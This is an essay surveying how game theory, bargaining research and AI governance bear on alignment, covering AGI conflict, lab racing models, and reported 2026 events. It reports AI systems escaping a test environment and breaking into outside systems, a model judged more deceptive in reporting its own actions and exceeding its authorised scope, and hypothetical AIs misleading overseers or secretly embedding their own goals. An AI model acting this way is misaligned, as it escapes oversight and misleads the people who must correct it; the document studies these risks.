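The paper's conclusion partly follows from its definitions. It describes a superintelligence that can predict everything except how the world will respond to its own release, and such a system would be bad at cooperating. A real one might learn to predict those responses. Some of the paper's examples also use the word "aligned" loosely. A recommendation algorithm that maximises engagement and polarises its users follows its specification, but it may not be doing what anyone wanted. The paper gives good reasons to train and test systems among others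 that respond to them, but it presents no experiment showing that current training methods can't produce a cooperative system.

### Leaving cooperation to the AI systems

The delegation argument comes in two forms that rest on different assumptions. In an online debate about research on bargaining between AI systems, one commenter argued that a superintelligence will have strong reasons to be good at bargaining, so it won't need humans to tell it the best mathematics for this, and they are unlikely to discover anything it would miss. This argument doesn't require the system to be aligned. Allan Dafoe, of the Cooperative AI programme, coined the term "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" for the similar idea that sufficiently advanced AI will be extremely good at cooperating with other advanced AI.

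Kosoy's version does require alignment. In reply to Critch's 2021 post, she pointed out that once people can align one system with one user, they can ask it to design cooperative AI, even if it isn't especially cooperative itself. She also said that uncooperative systems would have a reason to make themselves cooperative if they saw even a small chance that their peers would do the same. She found it plausible that cooperation could then reduce to single/single alignment, but said the question needed much more research. Her argument fits well with Christiano's view that existing institutions can absorb aligned AI.

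The defender of bargaining research in that online debate replied that real AI systems will likely be developed from today's language models and won't be ideal reasoners. They will pick up bargaining habits from their training and may follow them without much reflection. People can influence those habits now, but perhaps not after developers have finalized the training data for the systems that matter most.

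Knowing bargaining theory also doesn't settle which deal to accept. Suppose two companies' AI systems negotiate over a joint project. One insists on dividing the profits equally, and the other insists on dividing them according to what each company invested. Both principles are defensible, and the systems can fail to agree even if both understand the theory completely.

Critch worried that people would be unable to check the systems' answers. Kosoy's version has some protection against this, since an aligned system would try to explain its proposals honestly. The other version has no such protection, and misaligned systems that cooperated perfectly might avoid a war with one another but still act together against people.

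### Why intelligent systems might still fight

The fullest reply to the delegation argument is a sequence of three posts on artificial general intelligence (AGI) that the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, published in 2022. In the second post, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) call a conflict costly if everyone involved would have preferred the same alternative outcome. They ask why intelligent, rational parties would ever end up in one.

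Suppose two AI systems dispute resources worth 100, and each would lose 15 by fighting, whoever wins. If the first has a 70 per cent chance of winning, it can expect 70 − 15 = 55 from a fight, and the second can expect 30 − 15 = 15. Any peaceful division that gives the first system between 55 and 85 is better for both than fighting.

They might still fight if they disagree about who would win. If the second system also believes it has a 70 per cent chance, it too will demand at least 55, and the demands will add up to at least 110. The first system could prove its strength by letting the second inspect it, but the inspection might also reveal weaknesses. Even if they agree on a division, the first may grow stronger and demand more next year. The second has less reason to accept a deal now if the first can't bind itself to keep it.

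AI systems might be better than people at disclosing information and making binding commitments. But Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* lists two barriers to cooperation. The first is that when several powerful systems are emerging at once, competition may make it risky to adopt the tools that would help them cooperate. For example, a system that stops to build a way for rivals to inspect it might fall behind one that doesn't.

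The other barrier is computational. Reading another system's code doesn't necessarily reveal what it will do, and that system may also be trying to predict its reader. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that if each of two programs begins by running the other, neither will ever finish. The program that sometimes cooperates without running the other avoids this problem in the prisoner's dilemma, but real negotiations are far more complicated. Greater intelligence may not help much, because a more intelligent system also has a more complicated rival to predict.

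Even if both systems could commit and disclose perfectly, two other causes of conflict would remain, one of which is miscoordination. If each system commits to accepting no less than 60 of the 100 before it learns of the other's commitment, they will fight even though neither wanted to. A commitment is useful only if it is hard to undo, so a system may be unable to escape an early commitment even after it becomes wiser.

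The other is a preference for conflict. A spiteful system values its rival's losses for their own sake. In the example, fighting destroys 30 of the 100, 15 from each side. If each system values a loss of 1 to its rival more than a gain of 1 to itself, no peaceful division is better for both than fighting. Greater intelligence doesn't prevent this kind of conflict, because there is no deal to find, and it may make the fighting more destructive.

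These arguments show how advanced systems could fight, but the super-cooperative AGI hypothesis could still be mostly right. The Center on Long-Term Risk says disagreements about this work will likely be about how probable and how large different conflicts are, and the sequence doesn't estimate either.

### When intent alignment is enough

The sequence compares research on conflict with research on intent alignment, so it sets aside wars that people knowingly order. It focuses on "unendorsed" conflict, which results from decisions that none of the humans behind the systems would approve of after suitable reflection. Technical work aimed specifically at conflict is redundant if intent alignment prevents as much unendorsed conflict as anything could, and if no other approach can prevent such conflict without intent alignment.

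Intent alignment prevents much unwanted conflict. If a system learns from its training data to favor conflict and its developers didn't want that, it is misaligned, and fixing it is alignment research. An aligned system should also ask its overseer before doing anything irreversible, such as starting a war. Aligned systems would enter a conflict their overseers don't endorse only if they lacked some ability to cooperate or misunderstood what their overseers wanted, and if consulting the overseers also failed to stop them.

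The Center on Long-Term Risk describes several ways an AI system could fail to cooperate even while trying to do what its overseer wants. Developers might lock in a design that can't make credible commitments or disclose information, after which consulting anyone would be too late. The system might unintentionally distort its overseers' preferences, for instance by giving them one-sided advice about a rival until they approve of a conflict they would once have rejected. Or a catastrophe might leave the overseers unable to correct a system that has misunderstood them.

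The sequence also argues that intent alignment may not be necessary, because developers could make a misaligned system less prone to conflict. They would have to act early in training, before the system starts behaving well merely to get a good score. Suppose a developer trains two AI security guards side by side and keeps whichever scores higher. Each guard can then do better by lowering the other's score, so the training may produce spite. The developer can remove that incentive by rewarding each guard only for its own performance, without knowing exactly what goals the guards will acquire. Later training could still undo the benefit, and the sequence acknowledges that it is difficult to steer how a misaligned system behaves in a conflict.

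They tentatively recommend two kinds of research. One would keep aligned systems from making disastrous bargaining commitments early, and could lead to a manual for their overseers. The other would study how preferences such as spite arise in training. They also accept much of Kosoy's point, since aligned assistants might do this research far faster than people. They would therefore postpone any question that such assistants could answer in time, and focus on mistakes that developers or AI systems might make before anyone thinks to ask.

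## How governance affects the time, money and demand for alignment work

Alignment research takes time and money, and it makes released systems safer only if companies use its results. Governments, funders and company boards can affect all of this without having any ideas about how to train an aligned system.

### Demands that create work for alignment researchers

Critch wants computer scientists to anticipate governance demands, legitimise them by showing they are feasible, and then help fulfil them. A company can also legitimise a demand by meeting it, because its competitors then can't easily call it impossible. His example from 2020 is Twitter's decision to keep a policy on civic integrity, which he sees as a response to pressure from its own staff and from society. Critch warns researchers not to exaggerate how complete their solutions are, even if exaggerating would help a good rule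 pass.

A demand that becomes law can also lead companies to fund research. For example, if a legislature required AI agents to report accurately what they did during a task, every company that sells agents would have a reason to pay for better ways to train agents to report accurately.

In the comments on Critch's post, Daniel Filan objected that it seemed to treat governance demands as good by default. He expects many of them to be unjust and to do little for existential safety. He worries about rules that protect established companies, and about rules written by people who know little about an activity and don't care whether its legitimate forms survive. He thinks most people would describe either abortion law in many conservative US states or gun law in many liberal ones this way. But he thinks existential safety probably benefits when more people can make demands of AI companies, because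 nearly everyone wants humanity to survive and outsiders may be less biased than a company's staff about how dangerous its technology is.

Critch replied that he values some early rules, such as the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, because they start a process. The GDPR restricts companies' access to personal data, and he expects governments will eventually also need to restrict what AI systems do with the data, such as using it to work out how to manipulate people. He agreed with Filan that researchers should work on the legitimate demands. Each researcher then has to judge which demands are legitimate, and one who judges badly could spend years helping to entrench a few large companies.

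Such demands matter for alignment because, as Rohin Shah pointed out, developers need ordinary alignment techniques to turn a vague demand into something they can train and test for. Shah thinks researchers can also use these techniques to show that a demand is feasible before it becomes law.

Another commenter, Nisan, suggested that better alignment techniques might legitimise demanding alignment from companies, in the sense that they not sell products that do things no one wants. Nisan thinks the free market might not produce enough alignment without special effort, because a dangerously misaligned product could still pass a company's internal review and avoid immediate lawsuits.

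### A race between two labs

Competition can stop companies from using a safety method even when they know it works. Suppose two labs are racing to build a very powerful system, and each can develop it carefully or fast. The faster lab wins, and if both go at the same pace, each has an even chance. The risk of a disaster that leaves both with nothing is 10 per cent if the winner was careful and 40 per cent if the winner went fast. A safe win is worth 100 to the winner and 20 to the rival.

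When both labs go at the same pace and nothing goes wrong, each gets 60 on average, halfway between 100 and 20. Each can expect 0.9 × 60 = 54 if both are careful, and 0.6 × 60 = 36 if both go fast. A fast lab facing a careful one is sure to win the race, so it can expect 0.6 × 100 = 60, and the careful lab can expect 0.6 × 20 = 12. Each lab does better by going fast whatever the other does, so both go fast and the risk of disaster is 40 per cent.

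Suppose researchers publish an alignment method that cuts the risk of careful development from 10 to 2 per cent but doesn't help a lab that goes fast. Two careful labs would now get 58.8 each. But either could still get 60 by speeding up, so both go fast, nobody uses the method and the risk stays at 40 per cent. Even if the method made careful development perfectly safe, two careful labs would get 60 each, which is no more than a lab can get by going fast alone.

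| What changes | Both careful | Fast lab facing a careful one | Careful lab facing a fast one | Both fast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54 | 60 | 12 | 36 | Both go fast |
| Careful development becomes safer | 58.8 | 60 | 12 | 36 | Both go fast |
| Penalty of 10 for going fast | 54 | 50 | 12 | 26 | Both careful if each trusts the other, otherwise both fast |
| Penalty of 30 for going fast | 54 | 30 | 12 | 6 | Both careful |
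| Careful development becomes as quick as fast development | 54 | 39 | 51 | 36 | Both careful |

A penalty for going fast changes each lab's incentives in the race. Without a penalty, a lab gains 6 by going fast if its rival is careful and 24 if its rival is fast. With a penalty between 6 and 24, each lab will be careful only if it expects the other to be careful too. Inspectors who can confirm that the rival is careful could then do as much good as a larger penalty.

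The alignment method becomes valuable once such rules exist, because it cuts the remaining risk from 10 to 2 per cent. It also makes the rules easier to maintain, since a lab gains only 1.2 instead of 6 by breaking them.

The last row needs no change in the rules. If researchers find a way to be careful without losing speed, a careful lab has an even chance against a fast one, and both labs prefer to be careful. This supports Christiano's aim of reducing the alignment tax. How much alignment needs governance therefore depends partly on how much time the available methods take. *Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment*, a post addressed to effective altruists, predicts that they will take enough time to matter. A lab might ignore an outside researcher's safeguard because adopting it would take time and effort.

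### Racing models with leaders and followers

Real labs differ in ability and can choose from more than two speeds. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race in which each lab chooses any safety level from 0 to 1. A lab's score is its ability minus its safety level. The lab with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster.

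A lab that is ahead can use its lead to be safer. Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead by 0.2, and that a lab's safety level is the chance that it avoids disaster if it wins. If the rival thinks losing is as bad as a disaster, it will take any risk to win, and the leader can stay ahead only by keeping its safety level to 0.2. If the rival values the leader's safe win half as much as its own, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.4. The rival would then have to cut its own safety below 0.2 to overtake, and it prefers a 40 per cent chance of the leader's safe win to a less than 20 per cent chance of its own.

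Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more competitors and more hostility between them can increase the danger. Better information about one another's abilities can also increase it, because labs that know they are almost level have the strongest reason to skimp on safety. A government that wants labs to trust one another might therefore do better to verify their safety measures than to publicise who is ahead.

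Later work by Robert Trager and colleagues deals with trade-offs between safety and performance, where a developer may respond to a safety discovery by taking more risks elsewhere. In the two-lab race, this can increase the overall risk. Suppose fast development has a 50 per cent risk of disaster. A lab that speeds up against a careful rival gets 50, less than the 54 it gets by staying careful, so two careful labs have no reason to change. If a new method cuts the risk of fast development to 40 per cent, speeding up becomes worth 60. Both labs then go fast, and the overall risk rises from 10 to 40 per cent. The method would make everyone safer only if it brought the risk of fast development below 10 per cent.

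These models help identify questions to ask about a proposed safety method, such as whether it slows developers down and whether it gives them more reason to rush. But their numbers are invented, and they can't show how actual labs behave.

### Public money for alignment research

Alignment researchers can benefit from governance without studying it, but they need other people to do the governing, such as officials who create funds, legislators who draft rules or boards that postpone releases.

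Grants are the most direct example. The Alignment Project has over £27 million and offers awards of up to £1 million, sometimes more. Public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia support it, along with companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. It funded the mechanism design paper by Bergemann, Koh and Morris, so at least some of the money has gone into new alignment theory.

Alignment work almost certainly increased in this case, though probably by less than £27 million worth. Some of the researchers might have found other funding, and some of the companies might have spent their contributions on alignment anyway.

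### MIRI's turn to policy

By contrast, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) moved from alignment research to policy. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI judged it very unlikely that alignment researchers would make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. In its *April 2024 Newsletter*, MIRI named public communication and policy change as its new top priority. It had become more hopeful about agreements between governments to hold back frontier AI for a very long time. By December, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended frontier AI research.

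MIRI's own alignment work fell as a result. In a reply to Roko on the Effective Altruism Forum, a member of MIRI's communications team wrote that it still did some alignment research, "though much less than before". The loss may have been large in agent foundations, the study of basic concepts such as what an agent is and how it should make decisions. In 2020 Critch guessed that MIRI was responsible for about half of the world's progress in that field.

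The overall effect of such a move on alignment depends on how much time it gives other researchers. Suppose there are 200 alignment researchers and ten of them leave to work on policy for five years. The field loses 50 researcher-years. If their work leads to a five-year delay, the other 190 gain 950 researcher-years. The move therefore increases expected researcher-years if it raises the chance of such a delay by more than about 5 percentage points. This assumes that the researchers are interchangeable and that the remaining 190 would use the time well.

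MIRI's Technical Governance Team studies how to reach international agreements, secure AI models against theft, and make it possible to shut down dangerous development if countries agree to. In comments on US government guidance, it also suggested that a federal risk profile for generative AI should include risks from misaligned systems. If officials accept advice of this kind, companies have more reason to check for misalignment.

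The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports putting significant effort into restraint, but opposes the safety community effectively giving up on technical progress. It warns that the costs of restraint may eventually outweigh the benefits of the available options, even while a significant risk of misalignment remains. If a delay ends before anyone has solved alignment, the technical work done during the delay reduces that risk.

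### The letter from lab employees

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Anca Dragan, who heads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind and co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, also signed.

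The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing frontier development, but didn't ask any company to slow down immediately. Their reason, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, was that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explicitly compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma. It has the same structure as the two-lab race, with verification in place of trust.

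The letter came a week after OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause its own training. A commenter on the post for effective altruists had predicted that no AI company would ever pause its research to let alignment catch up. The 2026 pause suggests that prediction was too pessimistic, though OpenAI paused after a security breach and did not wait for anyone to solve alignment.

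The letter did not by itself increase alignment work. Its signers wanted the option to gain time for several purposes, including better security and oversight. If a government stopped large training runs for six months, engineers could spend those months on alignment or on making existing products cheaper.

A statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) calls more specifically on frontier labs to negotiate a common pace that outsiders can verify, and to work together until progress on alignment and safety has "demonstrably surpassed" the race for capability. To comply, someone would have to measure progress in alignment and compare it with progress in capability. There is no agreed way to do either, so the demand would create technical work of the kind Shah described.

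### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes these as tests of whether the model stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported its own actions.

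The decision shows that alignment research can affect what a company releases, since OpenAI would have had less reason to stop without those evaluations. A required score also gives a company a reason to pay for alignment work, because it can't sell the model until the model reaches that score. This fits Critch's description of companies waiting until a product is reliable enough. A better alignment method might have allowed OpenAI to release the model in October.

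However, a fixed test is only a rough guide to alignment. Developers under pressure to pass may train a model to do well on the test without changing how it behaves elsewhere.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. The two-lab race is a reason to agree, because a company that holds back a model on its own may lose customers to a less careful rival, and it can lower its standard whenever keeping it becomes too expensive.

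OpenAI has since supported stricter requirements. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It hopes these documents will eventually become safety cases, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. If a regulator enforced this requirement, a company would need evidence about its model's alignment to keep training it.

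OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, describes a more visible increase in work. Four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, are working inside the company to evaluate the alignment of its models, as well as its safeguards and monitoring. This adds to research on detecting misalignment, which is only part of fixing it.

### Amodei's proposals and Anthropic's delay

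At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed US legislation based on five principles. It would require companies to assess risks, accept testing and audits, and give evaluators access similar to an employee's. It would also limit how fast AI systems could take over the work of improving AI, and control the overall pace of frontier development. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that people outside Anthropic responded coolly.

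Anthropic also acted without waiting for a law. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. It also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The main purposes were to protect the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) and to improve its alignment.

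Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Such a delay would use up about half of a three-month lead. Similarly, the leader in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman can take some safety precautions, but only as many as its lead allows.

It is harder to tell how much extra alignment work the delay produced. In the comments on a post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, RogerDearnaley wrote that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. Archimedes asked whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. If the researchers have moved, their move is better evidence of extra alignment work than the delay is.

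Amodei hopes that good practices will spread through a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then become much more interested in it. In the two-lab race, a hiring advantage worth more than 6 would have the same effect as a penalty of that size, as long as the rival was also careful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the "Race to the Top" effect but considers Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. He objects that Anthropic also encourages others to race towards superintelligence.

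Karpf (2026) wrote *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* after Amodei's first essay on the subject in September. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should police itself, especially under rules suggested by the company that is currently winning. This is close to Filan's concern about regulatory capture. Amodei's proposals would leave states free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies that complied with the federal rules could still be sued for the harm they cause. Mowshowitz supports both points but doesn't think lawsuits are enough, because the worst disasters might leave no court to award damages.

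In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk from AI very small would take many years of slowdown, even if AI systems help with the safety research. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate one. Dario Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and believes that developers can build AI safely if they make the right choices.

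Their disagreement depends partly on how hard alignment is. A commenter on the post for effective altruists argued that if alignment is very hard, the most important governance work is probably to make sure that somebody solves it, for example by delaying AI systems until there is good reason to trust them. If alignment is easy, the commenter added, governance work would do more good by preventing criminals from misusing AI or governments from using it in ways that lead to a catastrophic war.

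## What alignment researchers gain from reading in these fields

Governments can fund alignment research, and companies can delay a release to make time for it, even if no alignment researcher has ever read any political science. Whether reading about governance, bargaining or games makes someone better at alignment is a separate question, and the most direct answers come from experienced researchers' advice about what to study.

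### Critch's two scores

In his 2020 post, Critch gave ten research areas separate scores out of 10 for helpfulness to existential safety and for educational value to the researcher. These seven areas show how far apart the scores can be:

| Area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Critch's reason for the educational score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability in machine learning | 8 | 3 | There is very little technical work to learn from |
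| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | Some systems turn out to be understandable without performing much worse |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | Nobody can contribute to the field without learning it |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 7 | Researchers must think about real people, in situations too complex for those people to follow |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | It does the most to question assumptions behind plans for existential safety |
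| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 6 | Researchers see for themselves how hard it is to make many agents behave well |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | Machines may need to understand people's preferences in order to respect them |

Accountability research aims to make it easier to hold people and institutions responsible for what machine learning systems do. It is the area closest to governance, and it ties for the highest helpfulness score. It has the lowest educational score of all ten because so few people had done technical work on accountability that there wasn't much to study, but Critch didn't want the score to discourage anyone from contributing. He pointed out that drug companies needed certification and outside audits to develop synthetic viruses, while technology companies could experiment privately with potentially dangerous AI under no comparable rules. He hoped that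 researchers who saw how unaccountable AI products were would start to worry about the companies as well.

Across all ten areas, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.1, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. So if Critch is right, knowing that a field matters barely helps a researcher decide whether to study it.

Agent foundations has the highest educational score, and Critch's description of it includes game theory and decision theory. His thinking about interpretability shows how such reading can change a researcher's priorities. Some work in agent foundations shows that agents can cooperate more easily when they can see how others make decisions. Critch concluded that the most important use of interpretability may be to stop institutions that rely heavily on AI from becoming opaque to one another. An engineer who saw interpretability only as a way to find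 faults in one model might not have looked for that use.

Critch calls these scores "entirely subjective" and says he wrote the post with essentially no deference to other researchers. The scores measure learning about existential safety, which he distinguishes sharply from alignment. A high educational score therefore doesn't mean he expects the reader to get better at making a system try to do what its operator wants.

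### What study guides recommend

Nate Soares, in *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, tells aspiring researchers to start with subjects such as set theory, logic, probability and machine learning. Game theory appears later, under decision theory, because many open problems in decision theory involve several agents. MIRI's researchers studied programs that play a prisoner's dilemma by trying to prove what the other program will do. They used these games to investigate how an agent should reason about the consequences of its own choices, a question that applies equally to an agent acting alone.

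In the guide, Soares asks for little depth in game theory. He recommends a textbook that he had heard good things about but hadn't read. He also quotes another MIRI researcher, Scott Garrabrant, who found the introductory class in every subfield of mathematics helpful and the later classes much less so. MIRI has updated the guide only lightly since 2015, so it is better evidence about what theorists valued then than about what helps someone align a language model.

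Other reading lists also include these subjects. The *Annotated Bibliography of Recommended Materials* from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, whose researchers helped develop assistance games, lists game theory as a prerequisite alongside probability, logic and theoretical computer science. Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems safe even if they are misaligned (AI control), includes a week on governance and strategy in its *AI Futurism Reading List*. That week's questions include how AI companies will decide what to develop and deploy, and how the outside world will affect those decisions. The answers are useful to people who design safeguards, because safeguards only help if companies adopt them.

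Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell made a different recommendation in 2019, when they argued that AI safety needs social scientists. Methods such as debate depend on human judgement, so they can fail if people reason badly in ways that the designers didn't expect. Irving and Askell proposed experiments in which people play the parts of the AI systems, so that researchers could learn whether a method works before any model is capable enough to take part. They wanted social scientists, who already know how to design such experiments, to collaborate with machine learning researchers. Their argument supports mixed teams but draws mainly on psychology, so it gives engineers little reason to read about subjects such as treaties.

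### What developers and funders ask for

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* describes open problems that members of its alignment team thought were important. The last item, under "Miscellaneous", is "Learned governance for multi-agent alignment". The team expects that many AI systems may fail together through poor coordination even if each one is aligned. It suggests restricting what agents may do in particular situations, or rewarding them for behaviour that helps the group. Developers might learn these rules from observation, so that the rules adapt as new problems appear. The team invites researchers to use game theory to work on this problem.

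The team put it at the end of the list because it didn't fit the other categories, and describes the whole list as a tasting menu, so its position doesn't necessarily mean that the team gives it a low priority. But the other categories, such as interpretability, monitoring and oversight, contain most of the recommended work, and the team introduces them mostly without referring to economics or politics.

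UK AISI, the British government's institute, is more enthusiastic. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, which it published, lists economic theory and game theory together as one of eleven research areas, and cognitive science as another. The institute deliberately chose areas that it thinks the AI safety community underrates. But this is mainly a reason to bring in specialists. The economists the fund paid to write about mechanism design for alignment already knew the economics. A funder can believe that the field needs more economists without believing that its existing researchers should put aside their work to study microeconomics.

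### How much the fields overlap

*Theory for aligning multiple AIs*, an entry in an online review of safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 10 people work full-time on the subject. It names eight people and three organisations, including Lewis Hammond, Caspar Oesterheld, Vincent Conitzer and Richard Ngo. The estimate covers work that uses or develops game theory to describe how AI agents behave together, so it wouldn't include everyone who uses game theory to align a single system. If the figure is roughly right, a newcomer could meet most of the people in this field at one workshop.

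Experts seem to want more work on multi-agent problems. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate technical areas of AI safety and security, and 53 responded. They rated each area from 1 to 5 for importance and for how much progress $10 million could buy in two years. An area's score is the product of its two average ratings, so the maximum is 25. Forecasting which abilities will emerge as models grow came first with 21.3, multi-agent evaluation came seventh with 18.4, and multi-agent security came eighth with 18.3. Managing conflicts between different values, which is close to social choice, came tenth.

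All the multi-agent areas ranked in the top 30, but only 76 of the 105 areas on the list had enough ratings to be ranked. Only six or seven people rated each of the leading multi-agent areas, and just four rated the item on conflicting values. Respondents were also asked to rate the areas they knew best, which may have favoured their own specialities. The results can't be used to compare these areas with governance, which O'Brien and colleagues left out to concentrate on technical work.

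In interviews reported in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), governance research was one of the three directions that excited people most, alongside two technical ones, interpretability and tests of models' outward behaviour. One of the mistakes they most often saw in the AI safety movement was being too insular. They also commonly mentioned relying too much on theoretical argument, which is a warning for anyone who plans to bring in more theory from economics.

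In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used co-authorship to measure how insular AI safety and AI ethics research are. They collected 6,442 papers in the two fields from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Ethics here includes research on fairness and accountability, two of the areas that Critch scored. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same field. Five co-authorship steps from a safety researcher led to an ethics researcher in 16.9 per cent of pairs, compared with 21.5 per cent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random.

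The divide is probably less complete than the first figure suggests. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' stayed within their field. These figures fit together exactly if the calculation leaves out people whose papers contain keywords from both fields, who were 51 per cent of the authors in the network. Co-authorship is also a poor measure of reading, since an engineer can learn a lot from a legal scholar's article without ever writing a paper with that scholar. Counting how often alignment papers cite economics, law and political science would measure reading better, though authors also cite papers they have barely read.

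### The cost of reading

Reading bargaining theory takes time that alignment researchers could spend on experiments. Suppose a researcher expects to work 2,000 hours a year for five years and spends 60 of those hours on an introductory game theory textbook. The book makes up for the lost time if it makes the remaining 9,940 hours about 0.6 per cent more productive. Six hundred hours of graduate study would have to make the other 9,400 hours about 6.4 per cent more productive.

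| Time spent reading | Gain needed over five years | Gain needed over one year |
|---|---|---|
| 60 hours | 0.6% | 3.1% |
| 600 hours | 6.4% | 43% |

People who expect very powerful AI soon therefore have a strong reason to skip the graduate course but little reason to skip the textbook, which fits Garrabrant's experience that introductory classes helped the most. Researchers also have to compare game theory with other reading. Sixty hours of studying statistics might improve every experiment they run, while they might never use what they would learn about auctions in the same time.

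One argument for reading in these fields is that even a little helps researchers recognise problems that others have already studied. A researcher who finds that a model does worse on tests that lead to restrictions might spend months inventing a theory to explain it. Someone who has read about mechanism design would immediately ask what the model gains by failing, and could then consult an economist or have an AI model search the literature. As AI systems get better at research, the details become easier to look up, but someone still has to realise that relevant work may exist.

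But recognising a resemblance can also mislead. The economists' theorem on linear contracts can be mistaken for advice about how to reward an AI system, though it excludes catastrophic actions. When Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson searched the literature on agency in 2020, much of what they learned was why its results don't transfer easily. That was useful to know, but finding it out took more than an introductory textbook. Researchers whose problem already has the structure of a game, such as those who design debates or study collusion between models, therefore have the most to gain from this reading, and those trying to find out what a single neuron does have much less.

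### AI systems as readers

AI models do a growing share of alignment research, and they learn from published text. If reading about cooperation or good conduct changes how a model behaves, research in these fields could affect alignment even if no human reads it.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training small language models of the same design from scratch on different text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1 per cent of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. The team then gave each model thousands of situations in which it had to choose between two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor could build in the developers'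 goals or secretly build in its own.

| What the model read | Misaligned choices, situations like those in the added documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The last row is the most striking because the improvement carried over to situations the added documents didn't cover and persisted through the later training that turns a model into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the added documents about good behaviour made the misaligned choice 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary text.

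Some of the text that the filter removed was probably about AI safety, a field whose authors often describe deceptive machines. These results don't give them a reason to stop publishing. Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI, and after later training, the model first trained on extra stories of bad behaviour did better than the one first trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model if its earlier training data described that behaviour clearly.

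Choosing the better of two written options is also much easier than behaving well during a long task. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports that studies of similar training have had mixed results. In one, training on documents about a model's constitution improved its behaviour as an agent, and the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. In another, the effects tended to disappear when developers trained the model to reason, and more realistic tests showed no clear benefit. Models can also learn the content imperfectly, such as when documents contain negations.

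These experiments concern stories about how AI systems behave, but text about game theory may teach models something shallower. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) tests four models on famous games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, that appear very often in training data. When the moves were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", the larger models cooperated nearly 100 per cent of the time, even when the researchers changed the story or rescaled the payoffs. When the moves were called "Circle" and "Square", all four models played an erratic mixture. They had apparently learned responses to particular words rather than a general way of working out what to do.

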